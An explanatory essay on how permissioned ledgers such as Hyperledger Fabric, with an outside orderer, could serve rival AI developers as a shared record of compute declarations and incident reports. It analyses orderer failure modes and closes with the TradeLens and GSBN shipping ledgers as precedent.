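# Permissioned ledgers with a trusted orderer as shared records of AI training runs and incidents

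## What a permissioned ledger is, and what AI developers might record on one

A permissioned ledger is a shared, append-only record that only identified and admitted parties can read or write to. Members add entries at the end and never edit or delete earlier ones, so they make corrections by adding new entries. Each member usually runs a machine, called a peer, that keeps a full copy of the record and checks incoming entries. Bitcoin and other well-known ledgers are open to anyone, but companies have also adopted or piloted permissioned ones. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, gives supply-chain provenance and the auditing of transactions as examples. *Hyperledger Fabric* (Androulaki, Barger and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced one widely used ledger system, describes the typical members as organisations with a common goal that do not fully trust each other.

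In many permissioned ledgers, a party or machine called an orderer takes submitted entries, puts them in a single sequence and sends them to the peers. Several orderers working together form an ordering service. Hyperledger Fabric's *The Ordering Service* specifies that the orderer does not judge what an entry contains, except when the entry changes the ledger's own settings.

### Three developers and an orderer

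Suppose three rival AI developers, A, B and C, want to share two kinds of record. The first is the compute declaration, a developer's signed statement of how much computation a training run used or will use, measured in arithmetic operations. This count is a rough guide to how capable a model may be, which is why some laws attach duties to runs above a set size. The second is the incident log, which records events where an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set by its operator. It might also include near misses, which could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.

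Competitors sometimes share a ledger. Vera-Rivera and Hossain (2025), in *Decentralizing Trust*, give the example of telecommunications companies that serve the same area. But B's account of its own failure is useful to A and C commercially as well as for safety, and none of the three would happily let a rival run the ledger. So they appoint an outside orderer, O, which might be a trade body, a contractor or a public agency. Vera-Rivera and Hossain point out that a central party puts everyone at risk if an attacker takes it over or it goes offline. The size of that risk depends on how much the cryptography limits O's control.

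### Hashes, signatures and the chain

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function computes it from an input of nearly any length, and the output always has the same length. The slightest change to the input gives a completely different hash. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using SHA-256, a common hash function, in which the input "1" produces a string that begins 6b86b273 and "2" produces one that begins d4735e3a. Anyone can recompute a hash almost instantly, but no one has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 36 trillion years at the speed of the entire Bitcoin network in 2015.

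A digital signature ties an entry to its author. A holds a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. A's software computes the signature from the entry and the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key. If O changed one digit of A's declaration, the check would fail. (If a thief stole A's private key and signed as A, the check would pass.)

Signatures alone leave a gap, because A can always sign a second, more convenient version of an old entry and ask O to swap it in. Chaining the entries makes the swap visible. Each entry carries the fingerprint of the one before it, and its own fingerprint covers both its contents and that earlier fingerprint:

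fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(contents of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of the real 64-character ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | B reports that its AI agent deleted a customer's files | 7c1e | 40ba |
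| 3 | C declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations | 40ba | e95d |

Some months later, A wishes it had declared less and changes entry 1 to 1 × 10²⁶. The altered entry has a new fingerprint, say 2f08, but entry 2 still contains the old one, 7c1e. Anyone who recomputes the chain sees the mismatch.

A could try to repair the chain with O's help. O writes 2f08 into entry 2, which changes the fingerprint of entry 2, so O must rewrite entry 3 too, and the chain now ends in 91aa instead of e95d. The rebuilt chain is consistent. Its signatures are also valid if each covers only the contents of an entry, since A signed the new entry 1 and the contents of the other two did not change. B and C can detect the forgery only because they kept a copy of the old chain, or at least wrote down e95d. Working ledgers bundle many entries into a block and chain the blocks, but the logic is the same, and they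 also depend on copies that O does not control.

Seventeen years before Bitcoin, Haber and Stornetta (1991) described an arrangement very close to the one between the developers and O in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. A single service receives fingerprints from its clients, numbers them, links each to the one before and returns a signed certificate. They wanted to make it impossible for the service to cheat. It cannot insert a back-dated document, because the certificates that followed the false date would have to contain part of that document's fingerprint, and the service has already issued them. They wrote that the only remaining way to cheat is to prepare a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". The scheme needs at least some clients to keep their certificates.

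One remedy is to publish the latest fingerprint. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested doing this in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. The company Surety has run the scheme since 1995 and has printed its fingerprints in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020).

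Haber and Stornetta also saw a use that fits incident logs fairly well. A company produces many documents each day, and a few later turn out to be incriminating. If the company routinely time-stamps all of them, it is too late to doctor the incriminating ones by the time anyone knows which they are. A daily log of fingerprints would also show whether a document had gone missing. This is a reason for AI developers to log events as they happen, before anyone has decided whether they count as incidents.

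A record that has to last for decades may outlive its cryptography. NIST warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could derive private keys from public ones, and a signature would then prove little. The remedy of Bayer and colleagues is to time-stamp the old document and its signature together by a newer method before the old one fails. (The 1991 paper had proposed renewing the time-stamp certificate alone, which the later paper corrects.)

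### Why open networks pay for agreement

Bitcoin has no trusted orderer, and anyone may run a machine on its network. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, separate three difficulties that follow: nobody knows in advance who will take part, participants come and go, and one participant can pose as many. Ordinary voting fails under these conditions because nobody can calculate two-thirds of an unknown number, and a cheat can create enough false identities to form a majority. Computer scientists call the use of such false identities a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, these attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

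Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which machines race to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the next block. Yaga and colleagues give a small example where the puzzle is to find a number that, when added to the end of the word "blockchain", produces a SHA-256 hash starting with six zeros. Their computer tried the numbers one by one and needed 10,730,896 guesses, which took 54 seconds. For seven zeros it needed 934,224,175 guesses and 78 minutes. Each extra zero multiplies the work by sixteen on average, so the second search was unlucky. Checking an answer requires computing only one hash.

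The puzzle stops participants from gaining influence by registering more names, since someone with a thousand names and one computer has only the influence of one computer. Solving it uses a lot of electricity. Yaga and colleagues cite an estimate from around 2018 that Bitcoin used about as much as Ireland. Many newer open networks instead use proof of stake, which weights participants by how much of the network's currency they have locked up.

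A membership list removes the need for any of this. In the permissioned setting, as Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden define it, the designers fix the list of participants at the start and each participant has exactly one identifier. Real consortia also admit and expel members under their own rules, but everyone always knows who the current members are, so votes from A, B and C can be counted as the votes of three different members. If a member cheats, the others can expel it, or sue it, since it has a legal address.

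### What invitation leaves unsolved

Admitting machines by invitation settles who may take part and removes the puzzle race, known as mining. The machines must still agree on which entry comes first.

Suppose O runs three ordering machines in three cities, so that a fire at one does not halt the record. A's declaration reaches one machine at about the same time as B's incident report reaches another. Either entry can go first, but the machines must all use the same order, or the peers will end up with different chains. For this reason, the order of entries in a Hyperledger Fabric block may differ from the order in which they arrived. O could avoid this problem by running a single machine, but the record would then stop growing whenever that machine stopped.

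How hard it is for machines to agree depends on how they can fail. In a crash fault, a machine stops but otherwise follows the rules. In a Byzantine fault, a machine may behave in any way, including dishonestly, because it has a bug or an attacker controls it. *Hyperledger Fabric v3*, an announcement from LF Decentralized Trust, which hosts Fabric, explains that if a service is built to handle only crash faults, one misbehaving machine can cause others to see a different order of entries. B might then read a record in which its report comes before A's declaration, while C reads the reverse. When different readers see different versions of the record, this is called a split view.

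Some protocols can withstand Byzantine faults. They need more machines and more messages, but no puzzles. They also assume that only a minority of the machines misbehave, which is reasonable when different organisations run them but gives little assurance if O owns them all.

### Complete, in order, unaltered, true

According to Yaga and colleagues, users of a centrally owned record, such as a database kept by O, must trust its owner to back it up, check each entry, include every valid one and never change old ones. A ledger lets members check some of this for themselves. How much it helps depends on whether by trusting the record they mean trusting that it is complete, in the right order, unaltered or true.

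A ledger is strong against alteration as long as someone other than O holds a copy, but it detects tampering and does not prevent it. Yaga and colleagues object to the word "immutable" for this reason. The owner or consortium behind a permissioned ledger can legitimately replace any number of blocks, and depending on the set-up, a rogue administrator may also be able to rewrite history. Small networks, such as one with three developers, are more exposed. NIST names insider collusion as a notable risk where there are few participants.

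The ledger gives everyone one agreed sequence of entries, but it doesn't establish when the events they describe happened. Haber and Stornetta noted that a time-stamp is in general only evidence against back-dating, since any amount of time may pass between writing a document and stamping it. If C's model caused harm in March and C reported it in June, the ledger can establish that the report existed by June, but not when C found out about the harm.

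O's honesty matters most for completeness. O might leave out a report that B submitted, or delay it for a week. B would notice the gap in its own copy, and with a signed receipt from O it could prove the omission to A and C. NIST still rates permissioned ledgers as weaker than open ones on this point, because whoever controls them can in principle block entries or change the rules. Even if O is honest, the record will be incomplete if B never submits the report, and checking fingerprints won't reveal that it is missing.

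The ledger cannot show whether a declaration is true. If A signs a declaration of 1 × 10²⁶ operations for a run that used three times as many, every signature and fingerprint will still check out. Yaga and colleagues, who call this the oracle problem, write that a ledger may offer no way to detect false information from people or malfunctioning sensors, and that every digital system has the same weakness. Once A has signed, though, it cannot later deny having declared the figure or quietly replace it, so an auditor who obtained A's data-centre records would have a fixed claim to compare them with. I think this is the realistic benefit of recording compute declarations, and it is useful only if such an auditor exists.

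Custody of the record covers who stores it, who can read it, who can be compelled to hand it over, and who keeps it if the operator closes. A, B and C each hold a copy, which protects the record if O is dishonest or goes bankrupt. But this also means that B's rivals hold its incident records, and any court with power over A, B or C could order their disclosure.

The developers could instead record only fingerprints and keep the documents themselves, as Haber and Stornetta proposed to protect privacy. A fingerprint alone would not hide a compute declaration, because a rival could hash every plausible figure until one matched. A would have to mix a random number into the figure before hashing it. The resulting fingerprint is called a commitment, which A can publish now and later use to prove the figure by revealing both numbers. Whoever relies on a fingerprint must eventually produce the document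 behind it. If B loses or deletes its incident report, the other members cannot recover the contents from the 64-character fingerprint.

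## Hyperledger Fabric: how a separate orderer works and how it can fail

A, B, C and O could keep their record on Hyperledger Fabric, which is open-source software. By 2018, organisations had used it in more than 400 prototypes, trials and working systems, according to Androulaki and colleagues. In Fabric, separate machines order the entries and take no part in running or checking them. Earlier ledgers ordered entries first, and then every peer ran every entry. In Fabric, a few designated peers run the entry and sign the result, the orderer places it in the sequence, and then every peer checks it.

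Fabric used the older design in versions up to 0.6. Users often found that their peers held different records and reported this as a bug in the agreement protocol, but in every case the cause was program code that gave different results on different machines. In the newer design, a transaction that runs such code usually fails before it reaches the orderer, because the peers' signed results don't match.

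### Execution and endorsement

Suppose A wants to declare that a training run, A-17, used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The members have already agreed on a small program for adding declarations. Fabric calls this kind of program chaincode, and most other systems call it a smart contract. The program might check that the sender belongs to A, that the figure is a positive number and that nobody has yet made a declaration for A-17.

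A's software signs a proposal and sends it to certain peers, usually through A's own peer. Each peer runs the chaincode against its own copy of the record, without changing that copy, and gets two lists. The readset contains the items the chaincode looked up and their version numbers. Here the only item is A-17, which has no version yet. The writeset contains the changes the chaincode would make, here setting A-17 to 3 × 10²⁶. The peer signs both lists and sends them back, and this signed reply is the endorsement.

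An endorsement policy specifies which endorsements an entry needs. It can be a count, such as three out of five, or a logical expression, such as "(A and B) or C". All the endorsers must return identical lists. The policy does not depend on how much the members trust the orderer, and only designated administrators can change it. B's endorsement of A's declaration means that B's peer ran the agreed program and got the same result as the other endorsers, not that B inspected A's data centre.

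Rivals need to choose the endorsement policy with care. If member A's entries need member B's endorsement, B can block them by refusing to sign, and B reads each one before it goes on the record. Accepting any single member's endorsement removes the veto, but A could then run altered chaincode that overwrites B's current declaration. The other peers would accept the change because they check signatures and do not run the chaincode again. The older value would remain in the chain, along with A's signature on the change. An auditor's peer could act as a neutral endorser, but the members would then have to trust another outsider.

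### The ordering service and its five properties

Once A's software has enough endorsements, it sends them to the ordering service in one package with the proposal and the two lists. Androulaki and colleagues define the service by two operations. A client uses *broadcast* to submit an entry. A peer uses *deliver* to request a block by number, and receives the block's entries and the fingerprint of the previous block. The ordering nodes close a block when it reaches a maximum number of entries or a maximum size, or when a timer runs out. In a log with few entries, the timer will close nearly every block, and many blocks will hold a single entry.

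The ordering service has four safety properties, which rule out certain errors, and one liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. In these definitions, a "correct" peer or client is one that follows the protocol.

| Property | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Agreement | If two correct peers each receive a block 58, it is the same block. |
| Hash chain integrity | Block 59 contains the fingerprint of the block 58 that correct peers received. |
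| No skipping | A correct peer that receives block 58 already has every earlier block. |
| No creation | Some client submitted every entry in the block, so the orderer invented none of them. |
| Validity (liveness) | If a correct client submits an entry, every correct peer eventually receives a block that includes it. |

Only validity protects against omission, and it guarantees only that a transaction will be included "eventually", with no deadline. Androulaki and colleagues let each implementation of the ordering service set its own guarantees about speed and fairness. All five properties hold only if the service has no more faulty nodes than its design allows.

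### Validation

When a block arrives, each peer checks it independently. The peer compares the endorsements on every entry with the policy, then compares the version numbers in each readset with its current record. Suppose two of A's employees submit corrections to A-17 at the same moment, both working from version 1. Whichever correction comes first in the block changes the version number, so the peer marks the other as invalid. The same check catches duplicates, so the orderer does not have to filter them out. The peer then adds the block to its chain and applies the valid changes.

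Invalid entries stay in the chain, marked as invalid. Androulaki and colleagues say one reason to keep them is that an auditor may want to see failed attempts. Keeping them is also a hazard for an incident log, because if B sends a report with too few endorsements, the report does not affect the current record but its full text remains on every member's machine.

### What the orderer can read

*A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Ordering Service for the Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain Platform* (Sousa, Bessani and Vukolić, 2017) describes entries as envelopes that the ordering service gathers, orders and signs into blocks without reading the contents. The software does behave this way, but unless A encrypts its declaration, O receives it in readable form, with the figure and the names of the endorsers. The ordering nodes also keep recent blocks on disk, where O's administrators could read them.

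Fabric has two ways of limiting who sees an entry. The first is the channel, a separate chain with its own members and rules. A and C could share a channel that B cannot read. A channel hides entries from organizations outside it, but not from the nodes that order them. Members can assign different ordering nodes to different channels. Fabric doesn't coordinate the order of entries across channels. If compute declarations and incidents were on separate channels, no one could tell from the chains alone whether A declared a run before or after B reported an incident.

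The other is the private data collection, which keeps the data from the orderer as well. A sends the figure directly to the peers of the members allowed to see it, and the ordering service receives only hashes. Every peer on the channel stores the hashes, so a member who later obtains the figure can check it against them. A must submit the figure in a special field that Fabric leaves out of the ordered entry, because ordinary parameters reach the orderer in full. A should also mix in a random number, as with any commitment. O still learns that A submitted something and when, which may be enough to start a rumour if the log has few entries.

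### One node, Raft or SmartBFT

The members choose whether to have an outside company as orderer when they set up the ledger. Ordering nodes, like peers, belong to organisations, and Hyperledger Fabric's documentation describes members contributing their own nodes to avoid depending on a central administrator. O might run all, some or none of the ordering nodes. How much protection the members gain by sharing the ordering depends on the protocol the nodes use to agree.

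| Arrangement | Nodes that must agree | Faulty nodes it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Single node | 1 of 1 | None |
| Raft, five nodes | 3 of 5 | Two, if they only crash |
| SmartBFT, four nodes | 3 of 4 | One, whether it crashes or misbehaves |

The simplest ordering service is a single node. Fabric once had a separate version for this, called Solo, which was meant only for testing. Under Fabric's current documentation, remaining Solo users should run Raft with one node instead. With a single node, there is no other ordering node to check a dishonest operator.

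Working networks usually use Raft. The nodes elect a leader, which puts entries in order and copies them to the other nodes, the followers. The leader also sends regular signals to show that it is running. If the signals stop for a set time, such as five seconds, the followers hold an election. An entry is final once a majority of the nodes has it. With five nodes a majority is three, so the service keeps working after two crashes and halts after three.

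The majority rule works because any two majorities overlap. Among five nodes, two groups of three share at least 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 node, and that node passes on what the earlier group agreed to the later one. One shared node is enough if nodes fail only by crashing. But a dishonest leader could send one version of block 58 to nodes 2 and 3 and another to nodes 4 and 5. Each version would then have a majority of three, counting the leader, and the leader would be the only node in both groups.

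SmartBFT, the Byzantine-tolerant service that arrived in version 3.0, requires a larger overlap. Hyperledger Fabric's design document gives the rule. For *n* nodes, the number of faulty nodes that the service can tolerate is

*f* = (*n* − 1) / 3, rounded down,

and the number that must agree, called the quorum, is

*q* = (*n* + *f* + 1) / 2, rounded up.

With four nodes, *f* = 3 / 3 = 1 and *q* = 6 / 2 = 3. Any two groups of three share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 nodes. At most one of these is faulty, so at least one is honest and will not sign two different versions of block 58. Two conflicting versions therefore cannot both collect three signatures.

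The guarantee fails if two of the four nodes collude. They can sign one version with one honest node and a different version with the other. If two nodes crash instead, the remaining two cannot form a quorum and the log halts. A fifth node would not help, because *f* would still be 1 and the quorum would rise to four. LF Decentralized Trust recommends at least seven nodes for a working SmartBFT service and five for Raft, so that one node can fail while another is down for maintenance.

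SmartBFT nodes agree on each block in three rounds of messages. The leader proposes a numbered block. The followers check it and send each other its fingerprint. Any node that sees a quorum of matching fingerprints signs the block. The block is final when a quorum has signed, and the signatures stay attached to it.

The attached signatures let a peer check that a quorum of nodes agreed to a block. Users had asked for a Byzantine-tolerant orderer as early as 2016, and Sousa and colleagues built a prototype, but the Fabric community did not adopt it. *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus Library for Hyperledger Fabric* (Barger, Manevich and colleagues, 2021) explains that one of the prototype's defects was that each block carried only one node's signature, so a peer could not make this check from the block.

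The arithmetic also depends on the nodes having different owners. *IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a different permissioned ledger, gives the example of the Diem Association, a consortium formed to run a digital currency. The consortium had 26 members, so it could offer at most 26 independent machines. Three developers and O, with one node each, would have exactly four independent nodes.

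### Speed

Androulaki and colleagues measured over 3,500 entries a second from submission to the final record, with an average delay of about half a second. They tested simple payments in a made-up currency, using five peers in a single data centre and blocks of two megabytes. The ordering service ran on Kafka, a messaging system that tolerates only crashes and that Fabric no longer supports.

Byzantine fault tolerance slows the ordering service. Barger and colleagues compared seven SmartBFT nodes, which can survive two Byzantine faults, with five Raft nodes, which can survive two crashes. In one data centre, SmartBFT ordered 2,500 entries a second and Raft 13,000. With the nodes spread around the world, the rates fell to about 1,200 and 3,000. The researchers attribute the gap to the extra cryptography and to SmartBFT's rule of finishing one block before starting the next. These tests measured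 ordering alone, so the results are not directly comparable with the 2018 figure. LF Decentralized Trust reports about 2,000 entries a second for four SmartBFT nodes, but notes that the rate depends on hardware and network conditions.

*Arma* (Manevich, Meir and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this overhead by having the nodes agree on short summaries of batches while other machines distribute the entries. A prototype inside Fabric, with ordering nodes in Britain, France and Italy, handled roughly 20,000 entries a second, compared with about 2,000 before. A stand-alone version run by four parties reached 225,000 to 240,000 entries a second in one data centre and 150,000 to 220,000 across several. Its entries were only 160 bytes long, while a typical Fabric entry is about 3,500 bytes.

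Throughput hardly matters for declarations and incident reports. If A, B and C each made 100 entries a day, a year's record would hold about 110,000 entries, and a service running at 2,000 a second could order them all in under a minute. The developers can therefore choose SmartBFT over Raft without worrying about speed. Throughput would matter more if they automatically logged every action of their AI agents, but they could avoid the extra load by recording only one fingerprint for each hour's log.

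### What a dishonest orderer cannot do

O cannot forge B's endorsement or alter A's signed declaration, because it does not have their private keys. If it rewrote a block, the members' copies would expose the change. It can fill blocks with junk transactions, but the peers will mark them as invalid. Changes to the channel's settings, such as the list of members, need the signatures that the current settings require, and the peers check these themselves.

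All of this assumes that O does not also control the members' identities. Each organisation has a certificate authority, a service that issues the digital certificates by which others recognise its machines. *On the Security and Privacy of Hyperledger Fabric* (2021) identifies the component that manages these credentials as one of the most critical in the system. Fabric's documentation recommends a separate certificate authority for each organisation. If O ran B's certificate authority, O could issue itself a certificate in B's name and sign anything as B.

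### Dropped, delayed and lost entries

O might leave out or delay B's incident report, perhaps as a favour to B's investors. With a single ordering node, B can do little except complain. With Raft, B can send the report to another node, but that node forwards it to the leader, and a dishonest leader can still drop it.

To defend against censorship by the leader, SmartBFT has B send the report to every node, and each follower starts a timer. If the timer runs out before the report appears in a proposed block, the follower forwards the report to the leader, in case B sent it only to the followers to make the leader look bad. If a second timer runs out, the follower votes for a new leader. With four nodes, the change takes three votes. Each block records the leadership term in which it was produced, so members can see that the leader changed, but they can't tell from this whether the old leader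 was censoring B or had crashed.

Arma has a similar defence and puts a limit on the delay. Manevich and colleagues prove that an entry will appear within

*T*max = *F* × *T*censor + *δ*(*Δ*) + 2*Δ*

where *F* is the greatest number of faulty parties the system tolerates, *T*censor is how long the others wait before replacing a party that ignores an entry, *Δ* is the longest network delay and *δ*(*Δ*) is the time needed to reach agreement. In the worst case, every faulty party takes a turn at ignoring the entry before an honest one takes over. With four parties and a ten-second wait, the limit is ten seconds plus network time. The result requires B to have reached at least three of the four parties, and it applies only once the network is working normally. Complaints go through the same agreement protocol as entries, which leaves an auditable record of who accused whom.

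An entry can also disappear without any dishonesty. Fabric's documentation warns that a Raft service may acknowledge an entry and then lose it, for example if the leader crashes at the wrong moment. This weakens the validity property of the 2018 paper, since a client that submits an entry only once may never see it recorded. SmartBFT is safer because the followers keep the entry in memory until it appears in a block. With either service, B should treat a report as filed only when its own peer has received the block that contains it. Until then, B can keep resubmitting the report, because the peers will discard duplicates.

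B will struggle to prove that an omission was deliberate, because a slow network looks the same from outside. Herlihy and Moir (2016), in *Enhancing Accountability and Trust in Distributed Ledgers*, propose that a node return a signed, numbered receipt for each entry it accepts, which B could use as proof. They also propose rules requiring nodes to pass entries on in a fixed order and publish regular summaries of their queues. A node that must refuse an entry for a legitimate reason, such as a legal ban, would add a signed note and send the entry on, so the refusal would be recorded. They designed these changes for Tendermint, another ledger system, and a node can still refuse to issue a receipt.

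### A simulation of sabotage

In *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric*, Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm a minority of dishonest nodes could do. They simulated a Fabric network with 25 peers and 25 ordering nodes, in which three equally skilled clients raced to solve about 5,000 puzzles. The first client to get its answer onto the ledger won the puzzle, so in a fair network each client would win about a third of them.

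The researchers then made some of the ordering nodes leave out one client's entries whenever it was their turn to propose a block. When 30 per cent of the nodes did this, the client's share of wins fell by around 30 per cent, even though the protocol tolerates that many dishonest nodes. Honest nodes could not tell whether an entry had been left out on purpose or had not arrived. If more than a third of the nodes were dishonest, they could shut the client out completely by refusing to vote for any block that contained its entries.

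These numbers do not carry over directly to a Fabric network today. The simulated nodes used Tendermint's protocol, where the right to propose a block usually passes to a different node each round, while SmartBFT keeps its leader until the followers suspect it is faulty. Every small delay also matters in a race for first place. An incident report that appears one block late is normally delayed by a few seconds, which matters only if the members care who reported first.

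Sabotaging the peers worked better than sabotaging the orderers. Each entry needed endorsements from 12 of the 25 peers, and the victim won almost nothing as the share of peers refusing to endorse its entries approached half. A ledger shared by three rival developers would have even fewer endorsers to choose from. A policy that lets rivals withhold endorsement from each other's incident reports could therefore threaten the record's completeness more than a dishonest orderer would.

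### Reordered entries

An orderer can also arrange entries to favor one member. Suppose B reports a flaw that C's systems share. O reads the report, warns C, and places C's hurried report ahead of B's, so C appears to have disclosed the flaw first. Every signature is valid, and all members see the same order. Financial traders call this front-running.

A rule that the order must match the order of arrival sounds like an easy remedy, but the nodes may not agree on what arrived first. Suppose three nodes receive reports X, Y and Z in these orders:

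- node 1: X, Y, Z
- node 2: Y, Z, X
- node 3: Z, X, Y

Two of the three nodes received X before Y, two received Y before Z, and two received Z before X, so no single sequence respects all three majorities. Mahe and colleagues tried a partial remedy in which each peer numbers its endorsements and the ordering node that proposes a block treats the numbers as votes on the order. This reduced the number of entries that were out of order relative to when the peers received them, but it did less to protect the victim from sabotaged ordering nodes, except when network delays were small.

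Hiding the contents is a more practical defence for a small log. If B first records a commitment to its report and reveals the text only after the commitment has a place in the sequence, O doesn't know what the report says while it can still change the order, so it has nothing to warn C about. O can still delay everything that comes from B. One reversal proves little. Herlihy and Moir argue that systematic favouritism will show up over time as a statistical pattern, but in a log with a few entries a week that would take a long time.

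### Split views and withheld blocks

A dishonest ordering node can also create a split view, for example by sending B's peer a block 58 that contains B's incident report and C's peer a block 58 without it. Raft does not prevent this, and Barger and colleagues found that the peers did little to prevent it. By default, a peer accepted a block with one signature from any organisation in the ordering service, so a single dishonest node could sign both versions. SmartBFT requires a quorum of signatures on every block, and the peers check that the signatures come from nodes currently on the channel's list.

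A split view leaves better evidence than an omission does. If B and C compare their copies, they will find two different blocks with the same number and the same node's signature, which a slow network can't explain. Herlihy and Moir's protocol makes the same distinction, treating conflicting signed messages as proof and a skipped message only as grounds for an accusation. *Accountability in a Permissioned Blockchain* (Kuesters, Rausch and Simon, 2020) develops a formal method for proving that members can identify the guilty party when their records diverge, and applies it to Fabric. But somebody has to compare the copies. Public logs of web certificates address this problem with Merkle-tree proofs and outside witnesses.

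Shamis and colleagues extend this kind of accountability to cases where more than a third of the machines misbehave. In their prototype, each client gets a receipt that is signed by a quorum of machines and ties the entry to the whole ledger before it. If two receipts contradict each other, an auditor can replay the relevant part of the ledger and identify at least a third of the machines as having signed incompatible statements. This works even if every machine is dishonest, as long as a court or other enforcer can make the members hand over the ledger. The prototype does not assign blame for stalling or refusing to issue receipts.

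Under SmartBFT, a dishonest node cannot forge block 59 without a quorum, but it can still stop sending blocks to C after block 58, and C will think that nothing new has happened. To prevent this, Barger and colleagues have C's peer take full blocks from one randomly chosen node and only block headers and signatures from each of the others. If at least *f* of the header streams (one, with four nodes) stay ahead of the full blocks for longer than a set time, the peer switches to another node for full blocks.

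To save effort, the version proposed in Fabric's design document fetches headers only when a peer has reason to suspect that it is missing blocks, with an optional change of source from time to time. In a busy network, a pause in new blocks is reason enough, but C has less reason to check a log that may go days without an entry. Constant header streams would suit such a log better, and at such low volume they would use very few resources. A header with a quorum of signatures proves to C that block 59 exists, but not that the node withheld the block on purpose.

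### Leaks

No ordering protocol can stop O from copying data it can read. If an employee of O passes B's incident report to a journalist, the blocks and signatures do not change, so the ledger contains no trace of the leak. B may find out only when the story appears, and it will have trouble showing that the leak came from O rather than from A or C, which also have the report. Contracts and access logs at O might help identify the source.

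The defences against censorship make leaks more likely. Under SmartBFT, B sends its report to every ordering node so that no single node can suppress it, which gives every organisation that runs a node a readable copy. With four independent operators, the report could leak from four organisations instead of one. B can avoid this by sending the nodes only a commitment, or by using a private data collection to share the report with selected members.

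## TradeLens and GSBN: shared shipping ledgers among rival carriers

Container lines have twice built a Fabric ledger to share with direct competitors. The first, TradeLens, launched in 2018 and closed in early 2023. One of the competing carriers was also an owner, which is the arrangement that A, B and C want to avoid. Most of that carrier's large rivals had joined by the time TradeLens closed, although several commentators blamed the closure on the carrier. The other, the Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN), is a non-profit that still operates.

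Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues (2022), in *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption*, studied TradeLens through 24 interviews between 2018 and 2021. They report that one shipment can involve more than 40 organisations, which exchange documents on paper and by fax and email. A manager at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev told them that some customs authorities accept only stamps in black ink. If the stamp is blue, customs holds the container, and the brewer pays $150 a day for storage while it posts a new bill of lading, the document that specifies the goods and their destination. With a shared digital record, the brewer could correct the document in minutes.

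### Who owned TradeLens and who could read it

IBM and Maersk, then the world's largest container line, paid for TradeLens and jointly owned the technology. CoinDesk's *94 Companies Join IBM and Maersk's Blockchain Supply Chain* (August 2018) reports that they had first planned a joint venture split 51 to 49 per cent, but dropped the split after industry feedback. Under the new plan, each company sold access and kept the fees from its own customers. Sean Edwards, who chaired a trade-finance association, told CoinDesk that the invitation still amounted to "come and use our system".

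Maersk put its side of the project into a subsidiary, GTD Solution, which had separate staff and computer systems and was supposed to treat Maersk like any other member. The owners also set up an advisory board of customers. A Maersk manager told Jovanovic and colleagues that the board was a response to people asking why they should join something IBM had built for Maersk. The board advised on data standards and new products, but the owners had not settled its final form. The head of a shipping consultancy thought that Maersk and IBM could move quickly if they decided everything themselves but would alienate the other carriers, whereas a platform where many carriers have a veto stops developing once some of them are satisfied. He thought this had happened to INTTRA, a booking portal that seven large carriers founded in 2000.

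The owners gave up more control over the machines because they concluded that they could not run all or even most of the nodes and still call the platform neutral. Carriers could run their own nodes, known as trust anchors, which stored data and validated entries. Hapag-Lloyd (2019) announced that it and Ocean Network Express (ONE) would each run one. Jovanovic and colleagues write that the trust anchors took part in reaching consensus, but do not say who ran the ordering service.

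Each carrier had its own channel, so its rivals received its customers' information only if they were part of the same transaction. The ledger stored commercially sensitive data only as hashes. The underlying document stayed on one node, and other nodes on the channel could fetch it if they had permission. An organisation's permissions depended on its role in the shipment, so a port handling a container could see different records from the bank financing the sale.

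TradeLens was therefore less of a shared record among carriers than its membership list suggests. A carrier shared data mainly with its own customers, ports and customs offices, and the design kept that data from other carriers. Developers A, B and C, by contrast, would want an incident log that let them learn from each other's reports.

### How the rivals came to join

At first the other large carriers were reluctant to join, while ports and customs authorities were keen. By August 2018, TradeLens had signed up 94 organisations, including one rival line, Pacific International Lines. Marvin Erdly, the head of TradeLens, admitted that "we do need to get the other carriers on the platform" and that there was no product without them. Later that year, five other shipping lines and four terminal operators announced plans for GSBN. The Loadstar reported at the time that critics said Maersk's heavy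 involvement in TradeLens was alienating partners.

That changed within months. Zim joined TradeLens in April 2019, CMA CGM and MSC in May, and Hapag-Lloyd and ONE in July, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*. TradeLens then had all of the six largest carriers except COSCO, the Chinese state-owned group, which was helping to set up GSBN. CMA CGM had also been in the GSBN group.

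Andrés Garrido, who runs the logistics software company ChainGo Tech, says in PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens* that Maersk won over the other lines by changing the incentives and governance and by making clear that it would not see their commercial data. People at Maersk and IBM gave Jovanovic and colleagues another reason, which was that the carriers' own customers and partners had already joined. Maersk's ownership had put rivals off, but its size helped to attract these customers and partners. An IBM consultant said that Maersk's data alone covered nearly 20 per cent of the world's container traffic, so the platform was useful before any large rival took part.

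By December 2019, TradeLens had more than 175 member organisations and published two million events a day, such as a ship leaving port. When it closed, it had over 300 members and handled information for more than 65 per cent of containerised trade, according to GTR's *Maersk and IBM pull the plug on TradeLens*.

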